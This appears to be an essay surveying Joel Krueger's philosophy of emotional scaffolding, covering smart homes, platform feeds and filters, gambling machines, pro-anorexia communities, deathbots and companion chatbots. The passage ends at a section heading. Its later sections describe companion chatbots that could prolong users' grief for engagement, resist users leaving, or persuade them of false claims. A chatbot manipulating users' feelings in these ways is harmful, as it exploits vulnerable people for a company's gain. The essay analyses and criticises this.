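# Joel Krueger on emotional technologies, manipulation and design responsibility

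## How objects, places and people shape emotion

Joel Krueger is a philosopher at the University of Exeter. His main field is phenomenology, the philosophical study of experience as people live through it, and much of his work is about how thinking and feeling depend on the body and its surroundings as well as the brain. His university page, *Professor Joel Krueger*, also lists emotion, music, psychiatric illness and Japanese philosophy among his interests. With several co-authors, he has studied how people use things such as songs, clothes, phones, smart speakers and chatbots to manage their feelings.

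### Emotion regulation beyond the individual

Psychologists use the term emotion regulation for whatever people do to influence which emotions they have, when and for how long they have them, and how they feel and express them. Avoiding a dreaded party stops an emotion before it has fully formed, while breathing more slowly during an argument can calm anger a person already feels. People do some of this on purpose and some of it without noticing.

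Krueger and his Exeter colleague Lucy Osler argue that the dominant accounts in psychology place nearly all emotion regulation inside the individual. *Engineering Affect* (Krueger and Osler, 2019) relies on the psychologist James Gross's definition of emotion regulation, and Gross does leave room for the world. In his examples, a person may avoid public speaking because it makes her anxious, or take down a political poster before her in-laws come to dinner. Krueger and Osler answer that the surroundings in these cases stay fairly passive. They focus on cases in which the surroundings keep influencing an emotion while it develops, so that without this feedback the regulation would go differently or would not happen.

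The contrast is probably one of degree, since removing a poster can keep the peace throughout dinner, but music is well toward the active end. The listener's mood changes as a song unfolds. When she skips a track or turns up the volume, what she hears next changes her mood again.

Krueger calls supports of this kind affective scaffolding, where "affective" means relating to feeling. The term covers things, places, people and technologies that someone uses to create, sustain or change a feeling. He developed the idea in 2015 with Giovanna Colombetti, also at Exeter, and most of their examples come from everyday life. In *Scaffoldings of the affective mind*, they mention people who wear bright clothes on a dull day or a furry sweater to feel safe, and a gym-goer whose workout looks much harder once she finds that her music player has died. They also draw on the sociologist Jean-Claude Kaufmann,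 who studied women's handbags and found that they held things used to manage feelings, such as lucky charms, photographs, old theatre tickets and sometimes a small weapon that gave its owner confidence in the street.

Places can also shape the emotions of a whole group. In the early 1960s the Roman Catholic Church had priests face the congregation, and some churches later moved the altar from its raised, distant position to the middle of the nave. Colombetti and Krueger interpret the new layout as a response to worshippers' wish for a closer and more equal relationship with priest and God. The layout then strengthened that feeling and shaped how the next generation expected a church to feel.

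Other people provide our earliest emotional scaffolding. Young infants can do little to steer their own attention or calm themselves, so caregivers do it for them by rocking, singing and pulling faces. In experiments where a caregiver stops responding and holds a blank expression, infants disengage, grow distressed and try to soothe themselves, then re-engage quickly once the caregiver responds again. Infants of clinically depressed mothers respond less to faces and voices in general. Colombetti and Krueger interpret this as a sign that the infants have stopped relying on faces for comfort. This interpretation is reasonable, and it fits how adults drift away from a friend whose moods they cannot predict.

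### What gives a niche its power

A person usually relies on many supports at once. An affective niche is a setting that she has arranged, or settled into, so that it reliably supports certain feelings. The word "niche" comes from biology. A beaver's dam changes the river, which then shapes how the beaver and its offspring behave. The philosopher Kim Sterelny had used this model to explain how people think with the help of maps, notation and tools, and Colombetti and Krueger extended it to feeling.

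They also adopted Sterelny's way of comparing supports, beginning with trust. Trust here means confidence that something, such as a song, will have a certain effect on one's mood. It differs from trust in a campus map, which is the belief that the map is accurate. Trust in a support's effect on mood comes in degrees. An occasional holiday may cheer someone up without her counting on it, while many people count on music daily. Colombetti and Krueger put addiction at the far end, where a person regards the support as indispensable, and they admit that the line between ordinary reliance and addiction is fuzzy. This kind of trust involves no opinion about anyone's motives. A listener can correctly expect a playlist to calm her without knowing who compiled it or why.

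Individualization is the degree to which a support has come to fit its user. A professional cook's knives, for example, wear to the shape of her hand as she gets used to handling them. Colombetti and Krueger's best example of an individualized emotional support is a musician's instrument. After years of practice, it becomes part of the player's repertoire of feelings as well as movements, and one concert pianist told an interviewer that losing the piano would be her death. The more someone trusts and relies on a support, the more she adapts it to herself, and the better it suits her, the more she relies on it.

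A support is entrenched when a person is so used to it that it works in the background without her attention. Like Sterelny, Colombetti and Krueger treat entrenchment and individualization as a single dimension. Krueger and Osler separate the two and argue that trust and individualization make entrenchment possible. This seems better, since a room can suit a person long before she stops noticing it. People often discover how entrenched a thing was only when they lose it. One of the women in Kaufmann's study compared going out without her handbag to an amputation. Some awareness of an entrenched object can remain, however. A skilled violinist no longer thinks about where to put her fingers, but she is still aware of the instrument and of what she is expressing with it.

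### Stella's home

Krueger and Osler's main example is Stella, an invented woman who lives alone in a flat full of connected devices. When she comes home from work and greets Cyra, a digital assistant that runs through speakers around the flat, the lights go on at a level she chose earlier, the front door locks, the heating starts and her favourite band begins to play. Cyra reminds her to ring her mother about a doctor's appointment and adds groceries to the shopping list. Stella asks for ambient music and dimmer lights, lies down for fifteen minutes and gets up refreshed. While she cooks, she talks to her mother, who lives abroad, through a speaker in the kitchen. Afterwards she watches a trashy celebrity programme over video with her friend Charlie, who is in another city, and before sleep she talks to a chatbot that imitates her dead grandmother.

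Krueger and Osler call a home like this a techno-social niche, an affective niche that blends physical and online space and in which other people are present through the internet. Some of its effects are immediate. Ambient music helps Stella rest, livelier music helps her get through the cooking, and if her mother says something upsetting, she can ask Cyra for videos of puppies and kittens. Other effects build up over time. The same routines start every evening when she walks in, whether or not she thinks about them, and the security and familiarity they create come to shape how she habitually feels and expresses her feelings. She chose the devices and set up the routines, so the home suits her, and she knows how it will affect her mood. Once settled in, she can "offload" some of the regulating she would otherwise do herself and focus on dinner.

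Stella's evening is a thought experiment, so it is not evidence of how many people live this way or whether they feel better for it. Krueger and Osler say that they embellished it only slightly and that the technology already existed in 2019. They add in a footnote that shaping one's own niche is something of a privilege, because it takes money and a room of one's own. Stella does not fully control her niche either. Halfway through the programme she glances at her watch, sees twenty-three new work emails and starts composing a careful reply in her head.

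Krueger (2025) has since extended the example in *Home as Mind*, a blog post on his paper about dementia care. He describes homes in which AI systems, embedded in ordinary objects and rooms, do cognitive and emotional work for the resident. Unlike a notebook, which does nothing until its owner picks it up, these systems would act unprompted and keep adapting to the resident's values, preferences and behaviour. This might let someone with dementia live at home for longer. Krueger says that much of the technology already exists, though not all of it does. He ties the proposal to the philosopher Matilda Carter's idea of "non-dominating" care, which starts from the premise that people with dementia still form authentic values that carers must respect as far as possible. His worries include privacy, error and diminished autonomy, meaning a weakened capacity to direct one's life by reasons and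 values one accepts. The worry about autonomy is stronger here than in Stella's case, because Stella programmed her evening, whereas a home that learns by itself also takes over part of the arranging.

### Cause of an emotion, or part of it?

The claim that Stella's calm depends causally on the lights and the music is much weaker than the claim that such supports can be part of the emotional process itself, roughly as a pounding heart might be part of fear. The stronger claim comes from Andy Clark and David Chalmers's "extended mind" thesis. Their example was Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who writes everything he needs to remember in a notebook. They argued that the notebook counts as part of his memory because it does for him what biological memory does for other people.

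Krueger's position varies between papers. Colombetti and Krueger decline to choose a side, because they think the dispute has become a deadlock between people with different intuitions about what a mind is, and because both camps can accept talk of scaffolding. Krueger and Osler write that much emotion regulation "constitutively" depends on scaffolding, which is the language of the stronger claim. The fullest treatment is *Extended Emotions*, a 2016 survey by Krueger and Thomas Szanto, then at Copenhagen, which distinguishes things that only cause an emotion from things that form part of it. In one example, a woman called Inga comes home and lights candles to relax. Krueger and Szanto count the candles only as a cause, since they affect her but nothing she feels need affect them. They treat a musician and her instrument differently, because the two are reliably connected, influence each other,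 and together produce experiences that she could not have alone. The sound stirs a feeling, the feeling changes what she plays, and the new sound changes the feeling again.

Stella's home is a mixed case by that standard. The preset lights work like Inga's candles, except that they are on a timer. Her ongoing exchange with Cyra about what to play looks more like the musician's loop. Krueger and Szanto argue that people who build playlists and adjust the sound as they listen can form such a loop with their music.

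The main objection is known as the coupling-constitution fallacy. In *Defending the Bounds of Cognition*, Adams and Aizawa illustrate it with a joke in which a pencil thinks that 2 + 2 = 4 because it is coupled to a mathematician. Even if an object interacts very closely with a thinker, it does not follow that the object does any of the thinking. Likewise, a violin might shape a player's grief from one second to the next, but it could still be only a cause of the grief and not part of it.

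Krueger and Szanto reply that they never held that just any causal contribution is enough, and the example of Inga's candles supports them. But a critic can accept everything they say about the musician and still describe that case as a very tight causal loop. Krueger and Szanto concede that the notion of coupling needs to distinguish more clearly between causal dependence and real integration. Piredda (2017) defends the extended mind against this objection in *The Mark of the Cognitive and the Coupling-Constitution Fallacy*. In *Shifting boundaries, extended minds*, White, Clark and colleagues (2025) apply the thesis to smart homes and classrooms that learn about their users and operate in the background.

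The worry about manipulation does not depend on the stronger claim that Stella's home is literally part of her emotional life. If her feelings depend causally on her home, whoever can alter the home can alter her feelings. A landlord who controls the heating, for example, can make a tenant miserable to get her to leave, even if the boiler is not part of her mind. If the home were literally part of Stella's emotional life, tampering with it might count as interfering with Stella herself, which sounds more serious. But that charge depends on a metaphysical claim that philosophers have argued over since 1998, while the causal claim is hard to deny.

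### Where the help becomes a weakness

People who rely on objects to manage their emotions can be vulnerable even when no one is manipulating them. Krueger and Osler imagine Stella, who usually manages stress with her playlists, getting on a bus with broken headphones. The noisy children in front of her, whom she would normally not hear, now make her anxious. She may also get less practice at managing stress without her playlists the better they work.

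The problem is worse when somebody else controls the scaffolding. Because Stella trusts her home to produce a certain mood, she has little reason to check what else it produces. The individualized settings that let it calm her also record what affects her emotions, and would be useful to anyone who wanted to influence them differently. She may well miss a change to a support she no longer notices. Krueger and Osler conclude that people who offload control onto surroundings they do not control themselves are left "open to manipulation". For instance, the Instagram filters that Stella uses to cheer herself up may also feed her insecurities about her looks.

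Gambling machines, an older technology, provide the best evidence that the same features can serve someone other than the user. The anthropologist Natasha Dow Schüll studied the machines and their players, and Colombetti and Krueger use her work as an example of entrenchment. The industry builds the machines to speed up play and prolong it. Players can order food and drink without leaving their seats, and newer models adjust the payouts to each customer's style of gambling. Regular players described a state they called "the zone", in which they lost track of other people and eventually of the machine. One said the machine felt like an extension of her. She and Stella differ only in degree on Colombetti and Krueger's scale of reliance. The larger difference is that Stella arranged her niche for her own comfort, while a company arranged the gambler's to keep her playing.

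## Platforms, manipulation and control over one's own feelings

Most of Krueger and Osler's 2019 paper is about the good that the internet does for people's emotional lives. Near the end they turn to the harm, and in about two pages they argue that platforms leave their users open to manipulation. Their example is Instagram, which people open to see their friends as well as to pass the time. Krueger and Osler do not set the argument out in steps, but it has four premises and a conclusion:

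1. People hand part of the work of managing their feelings to online platforms.
2. Other people build those platforms and decide how they work.
3. The builders have purposes of their own, chiefly to keep users on the platform and show them advertising.
4. Users can neither fully see nor fully control what a platform does to their feelings.
5. Users are therefore open to manipulation.

Instagram's users could be open to manipulation even if the company had never taken advantage of them, just as someone who leaves her front door unlocked is open to burglary even if no burglar ever comes. The conclusion therefore doesn't establish that Instagram does take advantage of its users, which would require further evidence.

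Stella, the invented woman in the connected flat, decides whom to follow on Instagram and what to post, but the company decides how liking works, which posts she sees and to whom it suggests her account. Instagram used to show posts in chronological order and later began to rank them by algorithm. Krueger and Osler say that it did this to keep people on the app longer and show them more adverts. They cite no source for the motive, but it is a safe guess because the company depends on advertising. Stella opens the app to feel close to her friends, but the company selects the posts she sees for another reason.

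Their other example is the "beautifying" filter, which lets users change their skin tone, eye size or nose shape in a selfie. Stella uses one to cheer herself up during the working day. She likes the picture, her friends praise it, and she feels closer to them. But some filters produce anatomically impossible faces, and regular use may make her more insecure about her own face, or even push her towards disordered eating, without her noticing. This is plausible, but the paper offers no data for it. It also depends less on the company's motives than the feed example does, because Stella would be just as badly off if a charity had made the filter.

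### What sets the internet apart

An obvious objection is that other people make nearly all the scaffolding anyone uses. Stella did not knit her sweater or write her favourite songs, and she learned from others how to lift her mood with them. Krueger and Osler accept this, and even grant that every affective niche is in a sense techno-social, but they argue that the internet still differs from other scaffolding in ways that matter.

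Krueger and Osler use music as an example. For most of history, people had to go where the musicians were and had little say in what they heard. Record players, and later portable players, let them choose for themselves. With streaming, other people can again influence what someone hears. Friends in different cities can act as joint DJs and change the music while the others listen, or they can leave the choice to the app's algorithm. Krueger and Osler call the internet "hyper-social" because other people are present while someone manages her feelings, and what she does affects their feelings in turn. The internet is also portable, so she can take it into almost every other niche she has, and one phone gives her access to a huge range of supports. Finally, it is decentralised, in that no single person or company is responsible for all its content or for its emotional effects.

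These features explain why the internet affects feelings so strongly, but they do not fully answer the objection. Something can be social and portable without exposing anyone to manipulation. Decentralisation may even count against the argument, because it is hard to manipulate people through something that nobody controls. The answer must be that although millions of people write the posts, one company ranks them.

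Krueger and Osler only hint at a better reply. Instagram's owner can watch how people respond to the feed and change it while they are using it, whereas a clothing company loses control of a sweater when it sells it. In *Hostile Scaffolding*, Timms and Spurrett develop this point in answer to Kim Sterelny, who doubted that anyone would gain much by tampering with shared supports such as subway maps. One of Sterelny's examples is a maliciously wrong phrasebook, whose author can never know who will use it or what will happen when they do. But a casino or a social media company knows whom it is dealing with and can adjust to them.

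### Three routes to dysregulation

Emotional dysregulation occurs when the means of managing feelings disrupt or worsen those feelings. Krueger and Osler describe three ways the internet can cause it, only one of which involves manipulation.

Niches can conflict even when nobody is manipulating anyone. Stella sets up her office for calm and concentration by shutting the door, putting on headphones and blocking the internet on her laptop. Then her phone pings with messages from friends who just want to talk. On a bad day the group chat comforts her, but in the office it disrupts her calm and concentration. A niche works partly by limiting what a person can do in it, and a phone adds possibilities wherever a person takes it.

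The feed and the filters fall under the agency of others. The remaining route is overreliance. Stella would be overreliant on her office if she could not work anywhere else. Krueger and Osler argue that the internet makes overreliance worse because people use it for so many kinds of emotion regulation that losing it removes most of them at once. They mention Iran, where the government shut down nearly all internet access during the protests of November 2019 and people reported feeling distressed and cut off. The unrest was distressing too, so these feelings may not have come only from the shutdown. The example still shows how overreliance can combine with the agency of others, since people had come to depend on something that a government could switch off.

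They add a related problem they call overregulation, in which a person comes to depend on regulating her feelings, rather than on any particular means of doing so. Their example is Stella, who is anxious on a bus ride without her headphones.

### Influence, harm and manipulation

Anything that affects how a person feels, including the weather, influences her. Dysregulation is narrower because the effect has to disrupt or worsen her feelings, but nobody has to gain from it. Ryan Timms and David Spurrett, philosophers at the University of KwaZulu-Natal, use the term "hostile scaffolding" for cases in which somebody does gain. They define it as external structure that changes the demands of a task in ways that undermine the interests of the person attempting it and serve someone else's. Harm that is only a by-product does not count.

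Their main case is the casino, where the gambler has to decide whether to go on playing. In 2005 the casino company Harrah's planned a system that would use a gambler's history to predict how much she could lose before she gave up. Shortly before she reached this "pain point", an employee called a Luck Ambassador would appear with vouchers. Gamblers disliked the interruption, and casinos turned to subtler methods, such as sending credits straight to the machine. The machines also mislead people about the odds. On an unrigged mechanical slot machine, a patient player could learn something about her chances by watching the reels. On later machines, a random number generator determines the result before the reels display it, and the display makes winning look more likely than it is.

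Krueger and Osler do not define manipulation. A reasonable working definition is steering someone's feelings or choices in ways that bypass or exploit their judgement. Accounts differ on whether the manipulator must intend this. The table shows how all four notions apply to the Instagram examples.

| | Ranked feed | Beautifying filter |
|---|---|---|
| Influence | Yes, if the choice of posts affects her mood | Yes, since the picture cheers her up |
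| Dysregulation | If she goes there for company and comes away angry or sad | If she grows insecure about her unaltered face |
| Hostile scaffolding | If it keeps her scrolling when she would be better off stopping, and the company earns from the extra time | Only if the company gains from her insecurity, for instance because she uses the app more |
| Manipulation | If the company ranks posts to exploit habits that she finds hard to resist | Doubtful while she knows what the filter does; more likely if the company promotes filters to people it knows are insecure |

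The social media feed is the stronger case. Timms and Spurrett extend their account to social media, where users also have to decide when to stop and owners also earn money from the time users spend on the device. Interest in such harms has grown since. Giovanna Colombetti, an earlier co-author of Krueger's, co-wrote a journal introduction on the subject, "Introduction: Scaffolding Bad" (Spurrett, Colombetti and Sutton 2025).

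### Choice, intention and autonomy

Steinert and Dennis (2022), in *Emotions and Digital Well-Being*, argue that users keep their agency despite the power of social media over their emotions. For example, people post good news to feel proud or scroll to feel better after a hard day. Steinert and Dennis therefore warn against describing social media's influence only as manipulation, although they also think that companies design for short-term pleasure because it is profitable.

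They are right that users are not passive, but choosing to use something does not settle every later choice about how to use it. Timms and Spurrett make this reply about gambling. A customer may enter a casino freely, for fun, and still have to keep deciding whether she has had enough, and the casino profits if she never considers it. Likewise, someone who decides to open Instagram has not decided to stay for an hour. She may also have joined when the feed was chronological, before the company changed it. The objection does hold for a user who understands roughly how the ranking works, likes the result and stops when she means to.

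It is also unlikely that anyone at Instagram intends to make Stella insecure. If manipulation requires a person who means to bypass her judgement, then ranking software cannot manipulate her, although managers who tell engineers to maximise time on the app might. The concept of hostile scaffolding avoids this difficulty because it requires only that one party's loss serve another's interests. Timms and Spurrett include biological examples that involve no intentions, such as females of one kind of firefly that copy the mating signals of other species and eat the males that come. In a later paper, *On Hostile and Oppressive Affective Technologies*, Spurrett looks at technologies whose function is to harm or manipulate their users, beginning with the cigarette. A function can arise without a plan, for instance if a company tries many versions of a feed and keeps whichever one people use longest.

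A definition of manipulation that doesn't require intent can cover too much. A bakery that keeps its door open so that the smell reaches the street also profits from people's weaknesses, but few would call that manipulation. The looser definition therefore needs a further condition, such as serious harm to the customer or concealment from her. Krueger and Osler can leave that condition unspecified, since people are vulnerable whether or not anyone means to exploit them, but it matters more to anyone who wants to say whom to blame.

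The argument also depends on a notion of autonomy, which the paper does not define. Krueger and Osler write of "agency" and "control", but their whole account of emotion regulation is that people depend on outside supports, so their notion of autonomy must allow for that dependence. Otherwise Stella would lose autonomy every time she put on a song or rang her mother. On one such view, a person directs her own emotional life if her supports serve reasons and values that she accepts, and would still accept if she knew how the supports worked. Stella's playlists easily pass this test, but a feed that keeps her angry because angry people keep scrolling would fail it if she would object on finding out.

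### When users build the niche themselves

Users, as well as companies, shape online niches. Osler and Krueger (2021), in *ProAna Worlds*, study "pro-anorexia" communities, where people with the eating disorder anorexia nervosa meet online. Many of these sites present the illness as a way of life, though many also offer support for recovery. Journalists and doctors usually describe them as sources of dangerous information. Osler and Krueger point out that this doesn't explain why members stay long after they have learned whatever the sites could teach them.

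Part of their answer comes from the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen, who distinguishes an epistemic bubble, where people do not hear other views, from an echo chamber, where they have learned to distrust anyone who holds them. New information can burst a bubble but may strengthen an echo chamber. Pro-anorexia communities look like echo chambers. Members test whether newcomers are serious, expel those they consider fakes, and treat the objections of parents and doctors as proof that outsiders do not understand.

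Osler and Krueger borrow the idea of being "at ease" in a world from the philosopher María Lugones, who traced it to things like a shared language, agreed norms, friendships and a common history. People with anorexia often feel misunderstood elsewhere, or feel that others treat them as children or patients, but they find respect in pro-anorexia communities. One study of pro-anorexia blogs found that emotional support was the most common kind of support. This makes the communities "sticky", or hard to leave, so Osler and Krueger think that simply cutting off a patient's access may backfire. She may take the ban as further proof that nobody understands her, or as a test of her self-control. They advise clinicians to build trust first and help her find other places where she can feel at home. The advice is sensible but rests on thin evidence, since one of their main sources on leaving such communities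 is a study of six former users.

The argument about Instagram is hard to apply to these communities. The members build and police the niche themselves, and although it harms them, they are not exploiting one another for gain, so "hostile scaffolding" describes it poorly. Accepting the values her niche serves is also not enough to make a person autonomous. Many members accept those values, and some say that the community treats them as people who can decide for themselves, but they hold the values in a setting where they learn to dismiss every reason against them. If an account of autonomy is to rule this out, it must also require that a person be able to hear contrary reasons and take them seriously.

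Platform owners still play a part in this. Some members use Instagram likes to hold themselves to pledges to fast, turning a feature built for other purposes into scaffolding for the illness. The computer scientist Kristina Lerman and four colleagues compared discussions of eating disorders on X, Reddit and TikTok. According to After Babel's *How Social Media Pushes Vulnerable Teens Toward Eating Disorders*, they found that people sought support in similar ways on all three, but that toxic echo chambers grew where moderation was weaker, especially on X. The platforms may also attract different people, so moderation may not explain the whole difference.

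### What happens when someone changes the feed

Krueger and Osler cite a well-known Facebook experiment to show that posts affect users' feelings. *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks* (Kramer, Guillory and Hancock, 2014) reports that for one week in January 2012, Facebook removed posts from the feeds of 689,003 people. Some saw fewer of their friends' positive posts and others saw fewer negative ones. Each such post had a 10 to 90 per cent chance of being hidden on any one viewing. Control groups lost a similar number of posts at random. Software then counted the emotional words in the users' own posts.

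People who saw fewer positive posts used fewer positive words, by 0.1 percentage points, or about one word in a thousand, and those who saw fewer negative posts used fewer negative words, by 0.07 points. Both effects were tiny, at about a fiftieth of a standard deviation (d = 0.02), and the experiment measured words, not feelings. It is better evidence that users cannot see what a company does to their feed. They had agreed only to Facebook's general data policy, and the journal's editor, Verma, wrote in *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction* that the company might not have fully respected the principles of obtaining informed consent and letting participants opt out. The experiment also bears on the company's purposes, because its stated aim was to test whether emotional posts are more engaging. People who saw fewer positive posts wrote about 3 per cent fewer words.

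Newer experiments have asked people directly how they feel. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) describes a ten-day study on X. The study was published in *Science* in 2025. The 1,256 participants were American Democrats and Republicans who agreed to install a browser extension during the 2024 election campaign. After three days, the extension began changing some participants' feeds. A language model identified political posts that expressed hostility to the other party or contempt for democratic norms, and the extension either moved these posts far down the feed or added more of them. Participants rated their emotions from 0 to 100 in short surveys within the feed.

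Compared with the control group, anger fell by about 5 points and sadness by nearly 4 when participants saw fewer hostile posts, and both rose by similar amounts when they saw more. Calm and excitement did not change. This is good support for the claim that whoever orders a feed can alter how its users feel, at least for a while. In a survey after the experiment, Piccardi and colleagues found no significant effect on emotions, so the changes probably did not last. About 74 per cent of participants said they had noticed no effect on their experience of X. That fits the premise that users cannot see what happens to them, though the figure includes the control groups, whose feeds the extension had not reordered.

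Longer exposure did not produce a larger emotional effect in the biggest study of this kind. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) used a browser extension to change what 9,386 people saw on Facebook, Reddit and X for up to six months around the same election. They compared the platforms' own rankings with five alternatives. Four were meant to reduce political hostility, for example by promoting constructive posts or showing posts that challenged stereotypes, and the fifth added news to improve users' knowledge of current events. Participants' dislike of the other party relative to their own fell slightly, but their well-being did not change. The extension worked only on desktop computers, and most people use social media on their phones, so the study may understate the effect a company could have.

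Participants given the new rankings also reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, by about 0.04 standard deviations. Stray and colleagues do not know why, but suggest that the changes may have removed posts people valued. If so, the companies' own rankings give users some of what they want, which supports the objection that people choose these tools. The experiment did not test the switch from a chronological to a ranked feed that Krueger and Osler describe. Earlier researchers working with Meta restored chronological order on Facebook and Instagram and found no effect on polarisation, but that result does not show how the change affected people's moods.

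The study also complicates the premise about companies' purposes. If every platform had already tuned its ranking to hold people for as long as possible, any change to it should reduce the time they spend there. Daily use fell by 0.37 minutes on Facebook and 0.2 minutes on Reddit, but rose by 0.32 minutes on X. Companies may well want as much of their users' time as they can get, but X, at least, was not getting it by showing people the angriest version of their feed.

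## AI companions, deathbots and real feelings in make-believe

A ranked feed affects people's feelings through posts that other people wrote, while a chatbot can do it by responding to what the user has just typed. An AI companion is a chatbot designed or used as a friend, partner or confidant. Services such as Replika and Character.AI have attracted hundreds of millions of users, according to Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), who cite reports that as many as 70 per cent of American teenagers use AI for companionship. Krueger's main early work on the subject was about a narrower case, the deathbot, a chatbot that imitates a dead person and is built from the messages and recordings they left. Stella's chatbot grandmother is an example.

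### Keeping a bond with the dead

An older view of grief, often attributed to Freud, is that mourners recover by detaching themselves from the person who died. Supporters of the "continuing bonds" approach, which dates from the 1990s, think mourners can keep a relationship with the person while adapting it to their absence. In *Communing with the Dead Online* (2022), Krueger and Osler argue that a chatbot can help some people do this.

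Krueger and Osler start from what a mourner loses besides the person. People who are close develop "habits of intimacy", which include ways of talking, managing each other's feelings and spending time together. For example, a woman comes home angry about a colleague's remark, and her partner pours her a glass of wine and asks about her day. He may share her outrage or persuade her that the colleague meant no harm, and either way, her feelings change. If he dies, she also loses the person who would have helped her cope with such a loss.

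A chatbot that writes in his style could restore some of these habits. She could complain to it about work, or describe a sunset he would have liked. Just knowing that she can message it may steady her, as some mourners take comfort from being able to open a dead friend's Facebook page whenever they like. Krueger and Osler also draw on the poet Denise Riley, who felt that time had stopped after her son's sudden death and found some solace in staying in that stopped time with him. They suggest that messaging a chatbot can create short periods of this stopped time within an ordinary day.

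Krueger and Osler's main real case is Roman Mazurenko, who died suddenly in November 2015. His friend Eugenia Kuyda, a tech entrepreneur, built a chatbot from thousands of his messages and a large body of other Russian text. One friend recognised Mazurenko's way of texting, another user regularly vented to the chatbot about work, and Mazurenko's mother was grateful to learn new things about him. Other friends had serious reservations. Most of these reports come from a single news article about people who knew Mazurenko or Kuyda. They show that a deathbot can comfort some people, which is all that Krueger and Osler claim, but not how often it does or whether its users grieve better in the long run.

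### Would the chatbot replace the person?

The philosophers Patrick Stokes and Adam Buben worry that mourners will use deathbots to replace the dead instead of remembering them. Stokes argues that this wrongs the dead by using them as a means to the mourner's comfort, and that it implies they were replaceable all along. He compares it to buying a new pet of the same breed and giving it the old one's name. Krueger and Osler draw on work by Shelly Kagan and Michael Cholbi to add another worry. Grief is painful, but people learn through it who they are without the person they lost, and a replacement could prevent them from learning this.

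Krueger and Osler agree that replacing the dead would be wrong, but they doubt that many people will try. One reason is what they call thin reciprocity. A chatbot can answer, unlike a grave or a photograph, but it has no life apart from the user. A widow can tell it about her day, but it has no day of its own to describe. Krueger and Osler think users both know and feel this imbalance, so using the chatbot does not hide the loss from them. They also think users are engaged in make-believe. Kuyda wrote to the chatbot as if Mazurenko were there, without believing she had reached him, much as people carry on imaginary arguments with a dead parent.

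Stokes accepts that Mazurenko's friends were not fooled, but asks what would stop later users from treating a deathbot as a replacement for the dead person. Krueger and Osler answer partly that deathbots are imperfect copies, and that their gaps prompt mourners to adjust. This is much less convincing now, because chatbots write far more fluently than they did in 2022. The point about thin reciprocity holds up better, since even a fluent chatbot has no life of its own to talk about. Still, a widow could know this and keep putting off her grief because talking to the chatbot hurts less.

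Krueger and Osler deliberately assume that the dead person consented, and they leave companies until the end. They then warn that a company which earns more the longer people use its chatbot has reason to prolong their grief and to make it easier for them to slip into treating the chatbot as a replacement for the dead person. This is a large concession, because their defence depends on how mourners approach deathbots, and design can change that.

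They also consider only chatbots made after a death. Their defence would be harder to apply to a chatbot that imitates a former partner after a break-up, because the former partner is alive and may object, and the user might do better to let the bond end.

### Real feelings, imagined lives

In 2024 Krueger and Tom Roberts, another Exeter philosopher, extended the idea of make-believe from deathbots to chatbots in general. They argue that the user's feelings are real although the chatbot's life is make-believe, just as someone who cries at a film is really sad even though nobody has died. This view is now often called chatbot fictionalism. Users may take part in the make-believe without explicitly telling themselves a story, simply by acting as if someone were there, as people do when they thank a digital assistant for turning on the lights.

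Krueger and Roberts's most original suggestion is that people imagine a chatbot carrying on with a life of its own between conversations, much as sitcom viewers assume that the characters have been going to work and meeting new partners since the last episode. They think that the more users imagine this, the more attached to the chatbot they are likely to become. Users are more likely to imagine it if the chatbot remembers earlier conversations, or if it has done something in the meantime, such as arranging a meeting with a colleague's chatbot. Unlike a character in a novel, a chatbot also adapts to the user, much as a video game character might treat a player differently after she betrays him.

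Replika, the companion app that Kuyda developed as a successor to the Mazurenko chatbot, is a real example. One user, a polyamorous man with a monogamous wife, had a Replika partner whom he named Lily Rose. In 2023 the company removed the app's erotic features, and many users were distraught. One compared the change to a partner being lobotomised. When the company then let existing users return to the earlier version, Lily Rose's partner was delighted, but he began to worry that the developers would forget her and let the model become obsolete.

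The theory explains his case well. His chats are like scenes from a series, and he imagines the rest, including a past with Lily Rose and a future he can worry about. The replies reflect what he has told the app, which makes the relationship feel like his own. His delight and worry are real. But he also knows that Lily Rose is a product, since he fears a decision by its developers. He therefore has the knowledge that fictionalism attributes to users, but it did not prevent his worry or make him less dependent on the company.

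None of Krueger and Roberts's examples is a test of the claim about imagined lives. Months of daily conversation might have produced the same attachment in users who never wondered what Replika was doing overnight. Or people may imagine a life for a chatbot because they are already attached to it. An experiment could separate these explanations by randomly assigning some users a companion that mentions what it has been doing since they last talked.

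The claim is also in some tension with thin reciprocity. In the earlier paper, the chatbot's lack of a life of its own was supposed to keep mourners aware of their loss. That reminder will weaken as it becomes easier to imagine that a chatbot has been busy all day.

### Does knowing it is make-believe protect anyone?

Make-believe protects people from some mistakes. A user who treats a chatbot as a fictional character is unlikely to think that it suffers when she logs off. In a 2026 paper of his own, described in Neuroscience News' *AI Make-Believe Allows Deep Emotional Bonds Without Moral Guilt*, Roberts argues that this is why people grow fond of chatbots yet have few qualms about wiping their memories. The Replika users were very upset when the company altered their chatbots, though perhaps they were grieving their own loss.

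Roberts also warns that a likeable character can talk about real news and politics, and may persuade people of things that are false or unethical. Knowing the character is invented does not help a user tell which of its claims are true. Krueger and Osler also argue, in "AI Gossip" (2026), that chatbots can gossip about real people as well as make things up, and that this gossip causes harms of its own.

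Manipulation can work through feelings without any false belief. Horror films frighten people who know they are watching a film. Unlike a film, though, a chatbot can respond when someone tries to leave. Friend and Goffin (2025), in *Chatbot-fictionalism and empathetic AI*, argue that fictionalism offers insight into how people interact with chatbots but does not resolve ethical concerns such as emotional dependency, exploitation and loss of autonomy. They are right, because fictionalism is about what users take themselves to be doing, while these concerns are about what happens to them as a result and who profits. Users who know they are engaging in make-believe can still be harmed, just as people can gamble away their rent on something they know is a game.

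Krueger's best reply would be to agree, though he and Roberts don't spell this out. They say they take no position on whether emotional investment in chatbots is good overall, and they end with ethical worries of their own, including what companies may owe users who depend on their products. Fictionalism could still help locate the danger, because if users are not deluded, we should look at who controls the fiction.

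Another of Krueger and Roberts's examples supports this reply. The musician Holly Herndon made her 2019 album *Proto* with Spawn, a neural network that she and her partner created and trained partly on her own voice. She calls Spawn a performer and an ensemble member but denies that it is conscious, and its unexpected output gives her ideas she would not have had alone. But Herndon helped set the rules of this game and can change them, whereas Replika's users were playing a game whose rules a company could change overnight.

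This reply limits fictionalism. Krueger and Osler used fictionalism to defend deathbots against the worry about replacement, and it may succeed there, but it gives no defence against exploitation.

### Saying goodbye to a companion app

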